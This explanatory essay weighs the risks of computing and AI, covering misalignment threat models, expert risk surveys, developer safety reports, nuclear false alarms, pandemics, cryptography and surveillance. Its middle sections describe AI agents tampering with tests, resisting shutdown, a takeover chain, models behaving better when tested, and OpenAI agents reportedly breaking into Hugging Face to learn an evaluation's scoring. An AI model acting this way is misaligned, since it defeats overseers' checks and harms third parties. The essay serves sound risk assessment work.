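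It is therefore too strong to call general AI inevitable, at least in any particular decade. Once computers were cheap, somebody was very likely to try to build it, but how soon and with how much money depended on choices that could have gone differently. If general AI was bound to follow from computers, then a world with computers but without it is not a realistic baseline, and any judgment of computing has to include the effects of AI. If societies could have held back, that baseline is fair, and much of the responsibility lies with the companies and governments that chose to go ahead rather than with computing.

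### AI now does computing's work

Until recently, nearly all the help went from computing to AI. Now AI also helps advance computing. Google has used AI to help lay out several generations of its own AI chips. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. More code doesn't mean equally more progress, but AI has also begun to help decide what to try. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

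OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Epoch AI estimates that by October, OpenAI researchers' use of such agents was doubling roughly every month. Academic research is changing almost as fast. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

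It is harder to establish whether AI can now speed up its own development without outside help. Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating even with no more researchers or computing power. They measure AI's ability with an index on which successive versions of a model may differ by one point. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after its ability had risen 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09<sup>16</sup> is roughly 4), which is below the threshold, and the staff probably overestimated their gain.

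However, this result is sensitive to how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. The 15% threshold assumes a threefold improvement each year. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the reported 9%. A twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range in another survey, works out to only about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising.

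An experiment gives some reason to doubt that the threshold is close. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. People doing the same task charge the equivalent of about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents found easy improvements cheaply, but once those ran out, their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Newer models may or may not overcome this limitation.

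Even without a self-sustaining loop, computing and AI are getting harder to separate. In 2010, someone could have described nearly all of computing without mentioning neural networks. Today a database researcher may pay an AI company for an agent, write code with it, and publish a method that later agents learn from. Under the budget-share test, that researcher's contribution to AI would still be near zero. But if AI wrote most of the new database, the database's benefits are partly due to AI, and an assessment that excludes AI would have to exclude some of those benefits too.

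## How great are the dangers and benefits of advanced AI?

Advanced AI grew out of general progress in computing, so an assessment of computing has to include at least some of AI's effects on people. Writers on existential risk fear that AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend, that people will use AI to cause harm on a huge scale, or that humanity will gradually lose influence over its own affairs. Optimists expect AI to bring new medicines, faster science and protection from other disasters.

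### Systems with unintended goals

Developers give an AI agent goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that scores well in training and hoping that the agent learns the aim they had in mind. An agent that earns a reward whenever its program passes a test may learn to write good programs, or to tamper with the test. Researchers call a system misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.

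A misaligned system that tampers with tests is a nuisance, but to cause a catastrophe it would need goals that reach far beyond its current task. Such a system would have reasons to gather money, computers and electricity, which help with almost any such goal, and to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from achieving its goal. It would not have to be hostile to do great harm. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who thought an AI that was indifferent to people might wipe them out because its goal required "resources currently being used by humans".

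For this to happen, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Developers build AI that could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. At least one such system has far-reaching goals that its makers didn't intend.
3. Tests fail to reveal this, or the developer uses the system anyway.
4. The system tries to take control.
5. People fail to stop it.

If $p_i$ is the probability of step $i$, given that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of catastrophe by this route is

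$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5$$

Giving every step even odds yields an overall probability of about 3%, and giving every step 90% yields 59%, so people who disagree moderately about each step can end up almost twentyfold apart. People can also easily set the later probabilities too low by treating the steps as unrelated. If developers have already missed a system's hidden goals, they are probably less likely to notice when it starts to act on them.

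The AI in step 1 need not be general AI. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), AI could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. A system might only have to be very good at a few dangerous things.

### Misuse

Misuse leads to catastrophe only if somebody wants to cause mass harm, AI gives them an ability they couldn't have got from books or hired experts, and both the developer's safeguards and society's defences fail. The usual examples are engineered viruses, cyberattacks, and a small group using AI to seize power.

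Few people want to kill indiscriminately, which is the main reason to think it unlikely that anyone will use AI to do so. But once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it and try to remove its safeguards, so the danger depends on the worst of many users rather than the average one. Making AI more obedient doesn't help, because a misused system already does what its user asks.

### A gradual loss of influence

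Humanity could also lose control without any attack or rebellion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who think the risk may come from "complex interactions between multiple societal systems" as each drifts away from human control. Each decision along the way can look sensible at the time. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. Officials follow AI advice because it is usually better than their own judgement. A government that raises its taxes from AI companies and polices its streets with machines needs its citizens' work and cooperation less, so it has less reason to listen to them.

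This requires AI that does nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, and competition strong enough to put anyone who holds back at a serious disadvantage. Laws and elections would also have to stop protecting people who no longer had any economic power. This last condition is the most doubtful, because pensioners do little paid work but keep their property and their votes. But pensioners live among working people who expect to retire one day, and nobody knows whether the same protections would last if no one worked. The outcome would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never regain control.

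### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, in the largest survey of its kind (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some respondents received one of three questions about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The three questions differed in how they worded the cause.

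| Cause in the question | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

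The answers are inconsistent, because respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. Different people answered each question, but the groups were so large that the wording probably explains most of the gap. Wording affected forecasts of dates even more. Respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2047, but not to be able to do every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

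When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about AI's overall long-run effect, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Many researchers were evidently optimistic overall but still considered a disaster a real possibility.

Only 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more or less willing than others to answer. The respondents were also experts on AI rather than on forecasting. They thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize), but it took about three. In 2025, experts were still divided on whether AI would solve such a problem by 2040. In a survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario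 Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

The researchers may have judged the danger of AI correctly even though they underestimated how fast it would advance. But the faster progress leaves less time for safety research than they expected.

### Newer estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts in late 2025, in which participants answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The experts thought that if organisations and governments carried on as before, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They gave the highest figure, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm came from misuse, misalignment or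 accident. They gave competition between developers 16.6%. They estimated that five of the risks would remain above 10% with practical safeguards.

These figures are higher than those from 2023 mainly because "catastrophe" means something much milder. More than a million deaths would qualify, or more than $100 billion in losses, which is about a thousandth of annual world output. The categories overlap, and a single cyberattack could fall under several of them, so the percentages can't be combined the way independent risks can, where eighteen risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies.

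Individual estimates of the risk cover almost the whole possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the makers of AlexNet, has said 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25%. Participants in a forecasting tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Amodei's was for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which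 includes disasters that most people would survive.

Estimates depend at least as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked, and the median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% in the earlier survey. People who go to a talk on existential risk are presumably more worried than most. Expertise raises a similar problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. Learning about the risk may make people worry, or worried people may choose to learn about it.

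Warnings became more urgent in September 2026. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of risking human extinction in a race towards superintelligence. Another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term.

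By November, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In a 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, while 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

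Numbers like these show that serious worry about AI is common among the people who build it, and that those people disagree. But the numbers are poor evidence of the true probability, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way a weather forecaster who says "30%" hundreds of times can check how often it rained.

### Evidence from actual systems

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn about the evaluation's scoring.

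Developers now publish arguments for why their own systems are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) found a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that the company's safeguards would probably stop many harmful actions. The report also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed and behave better in them than in real use.

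In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

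If the models are safe only because their abilities are limited, that reassurance lasts only until they improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

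The broadest official assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts led by Bengio published in February. It covers malicious use, technical failures and wider effects on society, and describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before the evidence is clear, their rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, it may be too late. An October 2025 update presented evidence that AI systems that reason step by step are difficult to monitor and control.

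### The sceptics' case

In 2023, Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a statement that put extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. A few days later, in June, the computer scientist Andrew Ng raised a common objection in *Existential Risk?*. He struggled to see how AI could cause extinction at all, though he promised to talk to people who disagreed. He accepted that AI could be biased or inaccurate, displace workers and concentrate power, but expected these harms to be far smaller than its benefits to health care, road safety and education.

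Ng collected other people's objections too. Chris Manning thought that a "large, quiet majority" of AI researchers didn't share the fear of extinction and believed the risks could be mitigated. Emily Bender called the fear a distraction from real harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Marc Andreessen compared it with earlier panics over new technology, such as the worry that lifts would cause brain fever.

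The survey by Grace and colleagues later cast doubt on Manning's claim, because a majority of respondents gave extinction or something equally bad at least a 5% chance, though they may also have thought the risk could be reduced. The survey also gives little evidence that people worry about extinction instead of present harms, since 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. A 2024 column in *Communications of the ACM* complained, however, that the field did little about any of these concerns. Its author searched a leading AI conference's call for papers for the word "risk" and found only a warning that submissions breaking the rules "risk being removed".

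Andreessen's comparison is partly fair. Most alarms about new technology have been false, which is a reason to demand more evidence than a frightening story. But a list of false alarms leaves out the warnings that were correct, such as those about leaded petrol.

Klainerman is sceptical even after AI's successes in his own field. He accepts that AI can already improve parts of its own machinery, but thinks this is very different from a system that keeps improving itself without human help. He compares efforts to build such a system with attempts to create life in the laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components, but after seventy years they still can't make them work together as a living cell. He also asks what training objective could have led anyone to discover calculus or evolution, since great discoveries change the framework people had been working in.

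The comparison with life is suggestive but can't settle much, because life once arose without a chemist planning it. Klainerman's argument also concerns only runaway self-improvement. A terrorist doesn't need an AI that can invent calculus, and employers could hand over most decisions to systems that never have an original idea.

Other sceptics think the debate starts from the wrong picture of AI. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace that picture to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that it still shapes the discussion. This origin may explain the idea's appeal, but an idea from fiction can still be true. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the same institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate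 species.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change society profoundly, but at a pace set by people and organisations. A better model doesn't change how long a hospital takes to adopt it. They think many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved fast, and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. They want society to become more resilient instead of relying mainly on making the models safe.

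This is a strong argument against predictions of a complete transformation within a year or two. It is weaker against concerns about misuse and misaligned agents, because criminals and agents that break into computers do not have to wait for institutions to adopt anything. The same obstacles may therefore delay AI's benefits more than its dangers. A slow pace also does not rule out a gradual loss of human influence, though it would give people more time to notice and reverse it.

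### Mathematics and medicine

In September 2026, OpenAI's systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Klainerman reports that the work may have taken up to 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

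These proofs have few immediate uses, but they show that AI can now do some intellectual work that the best mathematicians failed to do for generations. Klainerman doubts that this makes mathematicians obsolete, because a proof can establish that something is true without giving much insight into why. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but mathematicians learned far more from Évariste Galois, whose theory explained which equations can be solved that way. Klainerman would welcome AI as a source of proofs while people look for the ideas that connect them.

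In medicine, the slowest steps still involve patients. On 9 September 2026, the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received rentosertib, a lung-scarring drug found with AI. Phase 3 trials are the large studies that usually come before approval. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (Insilico Medicine, September 2026) calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, and many drugs fail at this stage. Faster drug discovery would not shorten that wait. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether some testing could safely move from patients to computer simulations, and what regulators would have to change.

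Many of the hoped-for benefits don't depend on general AI.

| Benefit | AI it needs |
|---|---|
| Better weather forecasts and predictions of protein shapes | Narrow systems, already in use |
| New drug candidates | Narrow systems, followed by human trials |
| Proofs of famous conjectures | General-purpose models that may fall short of general AI |
| A century of scientific progress in a few years | Probably general AI, and much faster institutions |
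| Medicine that halts ageing | Unknown, though general AI might bring it sooner |

A society that stopped at narrow systems would therefore mainly give up benefits that are still speculative, though these include the most valuable ones, such as the very long lives that Bostrom considers. It would still face some dangers, since people can misuse a narrow system that designs molecules.

### Could AI protect humanity from other dangers?

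Some optimists argue that advanced AI would lower the total risk of extinction by helping people detect and prevent other disasters. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* reasons from humanity's long survival that natural disasters have at most about a 1% chance of wiping humanity out within a century. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from reducing dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Narrow systems could help reduce some of these dangers, for example by spotting an unfamiliar virus early. General AI might design better vaccines and defences faster than people could, but governments would still have to agree to use them.

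The argument also has to allow for the danger from AI itself. If all other dangers together carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the risk over a century would be about 9.5%. If advanced AI halved that yearly risk, the total for the century would fall to 4.9%. But if AI also had a 5% chance of causing extinction on its arrival, the total would be 9.6%, about the same as without it. With a 1% chance, the total would be 5.8%, and AI would have made humanity considerably safer. These figures are only illustrative, and the halving is the least certain, because the same abilities that help people prevent a pandemic could help someone start one.

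## Does computing raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and lasting tyranny?

Computing affected other dangers to humanity long before anyone was close to building general AI. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, began work on 10 December 1945 with a problem from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. According to APS's *December 1945*, the problem was probably how to ignite a hydrogen bomb.

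### Bombs, missiles and warning time

ENIAC had so little memory that physicists could run only a simplified version of the calculation, and they learned little from it. Better machines followed, and the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952. The atomic bomb had not needed electronic computers. According to Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, people working by hand and with punched-card machines did the calculations for two bomb designs in 27 months. A world without computers would therefore still have had nuclear weapons, though hydrogen bombs might have come later.

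Computers went on to guide missiles and to watch for enemy ones. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) explains how this left leaders with less time to decide. Once missiles are accurate enough to destroy enemy missiles in their silos, a country that detects an attack has a reason to launch its own before the warheads land. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. Only computers can analyse the sensor data that fast, so the time pressure that computing helped create also made computerised warning systems necessary.

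### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but didn't get one for lack of money. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

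In the best-known story from this period, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. He had not woken his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. The Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, links them to an alarm that began at about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980.

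That night a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty officer had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported that no satellite or radar had detected anything, and the screen cleared. Then it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A screen at the Pentagon later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The alert lasted 33 minutes. A command plane took off in the Pacific after NORAD had judged the data false.

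In their report for the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the error to a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a test message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. Borning adds that the system used none of the standard methods for detecting errors in messages. Three days after the first false alert, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

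Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and Borning agreed. The officers had good reasons to doubt their screens, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different command centres showed different attacks. Podvig is less reassured by the officers' performance. He asks why, if everyone knew the data were false, they escalated to a more senior emergency conference, and why the alert lasted half an hour. He thinks they kept following their checklists because no checklist let them say they didn't trust the machine. An AI system's polished assessment of an attack could be much harder to dismiss than numbers with stray twos in them.

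From the start of 1979 to the middle of 1980, the United States held four of these senior conferences. Simulated data caused one and the faulty chip another. The other two followed a real Soviet missile exercise and a radar's misreading of a falling piece of rocket. If $\lambda$ is the number of such alarms a year and $q$ the chance that one leads to war, the yearly risk is roughly

$$R = \lambda q$$

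Four alarms in eighteen months is about 2.7 a year. If $q$ were one in 10,000, the risk over a century at that rate would be about 2.6%. But Borning points out that $q$ would rise in a crisis, when officers would be less ready to dismiss an alarm as a computer error, and one side's precautions could alarm the other. If the world were in crisis 1% of the time, and $q$ were then a hundred times higher, the risk would roughly double. These values of $q$ are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

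NORAD fixed the obvious faults by changing the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report and by building a separate site for testing software. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. GAO (1985), the auditor for the US Congress, found that the system had gained backups but still used incompatible computers.

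### The Soviet side in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported one incoming American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he did so because he expected a real attack to begin with a barrage rather than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) stresses how tense relations were at the time, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe.

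The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is probably an exaggeration. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. But Petrov could not be sure how his superiors would react.

Another Soviet computer may have increased the danger without malfunctioning. Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and their intelligence services used a computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors to help predict one. According to a secret American review from 1990, published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the model's results soon turned bad for the Soviet Union, and by 1984 it rated Soviet power at just 45% of American power.

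In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer. Soviet forces responded by moving some nuclear weapons out of storage by helicopter and grounding most flights, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. The American general Leonard Perroots decided not to raise the alert level. The review called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" and concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". American intelligence had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Historians still disagree about the danger, partly because, as the National Security Archive (2018) notes, they have few original Soviet documents. Soviet leaders were afraid before they had the model, so it is hard to tell how much it added to their fear.

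### How computing helps to prevent nuclear war

People can also raise false alarms without computers. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders received four alarming reports. Borning recounts that the unidentified jets reported over Turkey were a flock of swans, the 100 Soviet fighters reported over Syria were an escort for Syria's president, a British bomber reported shot down had broken down, and a Russian fleet on the move was on a planned exercise. A general feared that the reports might set off NATO's plan for a single massive nuclear attack. With fewer computers, officers would have had fewer software faults to worry about, but also fewer ways to check such reports.

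Computers also help countries trust arms-control treaties by processing the satellite images and seismic measurements that reveal new missile silos or underground nuclear tests. Since 1992 the United States has relied on simulations instead of nuclear test explosions, which makes a ban on testing easier for it to accept. The same simulations also help keep its nuclear weapons usable.

Computer models may also have made leaders more cautious. In 1983, scientists used them to calculate that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter" and widespread famine. They could hardly have made such calculations by hand. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, later said this research had encouraged him to seek disarmament.

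Automation also has mixed effects on the risk of nuclear war. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could help a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if the leadership was dead and nuclear weapons had exploded. It left fewer people in a position to stop a mistaken launch. But leaders who trust such a system have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because they know their forces can still strike back after an attack.

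No one can add these effects up confidently. The superpowers have never fought a nuclear war, so historians have only near misses to study, and they disagree about how close those came to war. Computing probably adds most to the danger by shortening decision times, and it improves safety most by aiding verification and improving knowledge of a nuclear war's consequences.

### Pandemics

Biologists use computers to assemble a genome from millions of short fragments, which has helped reduce the price of sequencing a human genome from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000. Health agencies can now follow a virus as it mutates. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and within days Moderna and American government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. Volunteers received the first doses in March.

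Most people still had to wait until 2021 to be vaccinated. Designing the vaccine took days, but trials and manufacturing took most of a year, and faster computers would not have shortened those steps much. Computing still helped, because many more people would have died before a vaccine arrived if the design had taken six months longer.

Social media also made the pandemic harder to control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that quarantines and vaccination depend on public trust, which false claims and conspiracy theories can weaken. Recommendation systems spread such claims when they favor posts that attract attention. But social media also carried official advice and let scientists share results within hours, so its net effect on deaths is uncertain.

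The most serious concern is that someone could use computing to help deliberately cause a pandemic. In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called this possibility speculative. Developers now take it seriously enough to restrict their products. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people trying to make biological or similar weapons.

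An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Defenders would also have to detect the outbreak, test a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. The balance may depend on which side computing helps more with these physical steps. Governments could do a lot to help defenders, but they have spent little on some basic protections. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Toby Ord's observation that the UN's Biological Weapons Convention had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run.

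So far, computing has almost certainly prevented more epidemic deaths than it has caused. That record is a poor guide to the future, because one engineered pandemic could outweigh all those gains.

### Shared software and shared codes

Organisations share software because it is cheaper than writing their own and because more people check it for mistakes. But sharing software also means they can all fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computers in a given year. If their systems are unrelated, about ten fail each year, and the others can take their patients. If they all run the same program and it fails once in a century, the average number of failures is the same, but all 1,000 hospitals fail at once and none can take the others' patients. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers,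 disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals at the same time.

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that security researchers found two critical flaws in it with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October 2026, but word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

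AI helped the defenders here by finding the flaws first, but it also made the following days more dangerous because attackers could use similar tools to work out how to exploit those flaws. Fixing a flaw makes the software permanently safer, but only for people who install the fix. Owners of old or neglected systems may be worse off.

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, has the same weakness on a larger scale. Future quantum computers could break much of the cryptography now in use, so governments want everyone to switch to new methods. Many of these rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. If most of the world switches to lattice-based methods, a single mathematical discovery could expose much of its communication at once.

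On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) that the attack does not break the main American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue switching to post-quantum cryptography. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that separate, unpublished discoveries affect cryptography already in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). American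 officials responded by urging a faster switch, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

An earlier case shows that such discoveries can be valuable when they come in time. In July 2026, a Claude model working with one researcher took about 60 hours to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone depended on it.

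Even a very large software failure would be unlikely to cause human extinction by itself. Power companies could restart their grids, and people could replace broken codes. The greater danger is that such a failure would coincide with a war or an epidemic, when governments most need working communications.

### Could computing make a tyranny permanent?

Dictatorships have always needed many people to do their work. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. That October, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. The regime opened the Berlin Wall within weeks.

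Computers reduce the need for such people. Cameras with facial recognition can follow everyone in a city, and software can search every message for signs of dissent. A government can automatically block a critic's bank account or train tickets, without relying on a clerk or soldier who might refuse. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average, but if technology cuts that chance to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000 years.

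Surveillance appears to help governments suppress protest. Martin Beraja and three other economists found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a 2019 study that found AI surveillance spreading faster and to more countries than experts had realised, including advanced democracies. More than 2,000 American police and fire departments had partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company. Such systems can help a law-abiding government solve crimes, but a later government that broke the law would inherit them.

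Networks have helped opponents of governments too. Phones let people film police violence, and encryption lets them organise in private. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) estimate that a 10% increase in a city's users of VK, Russia's main social network, raised the number of protesters there by 19% during the 2011 protests, mainly by making it easier to coordinate. But VK also increased support for the government.

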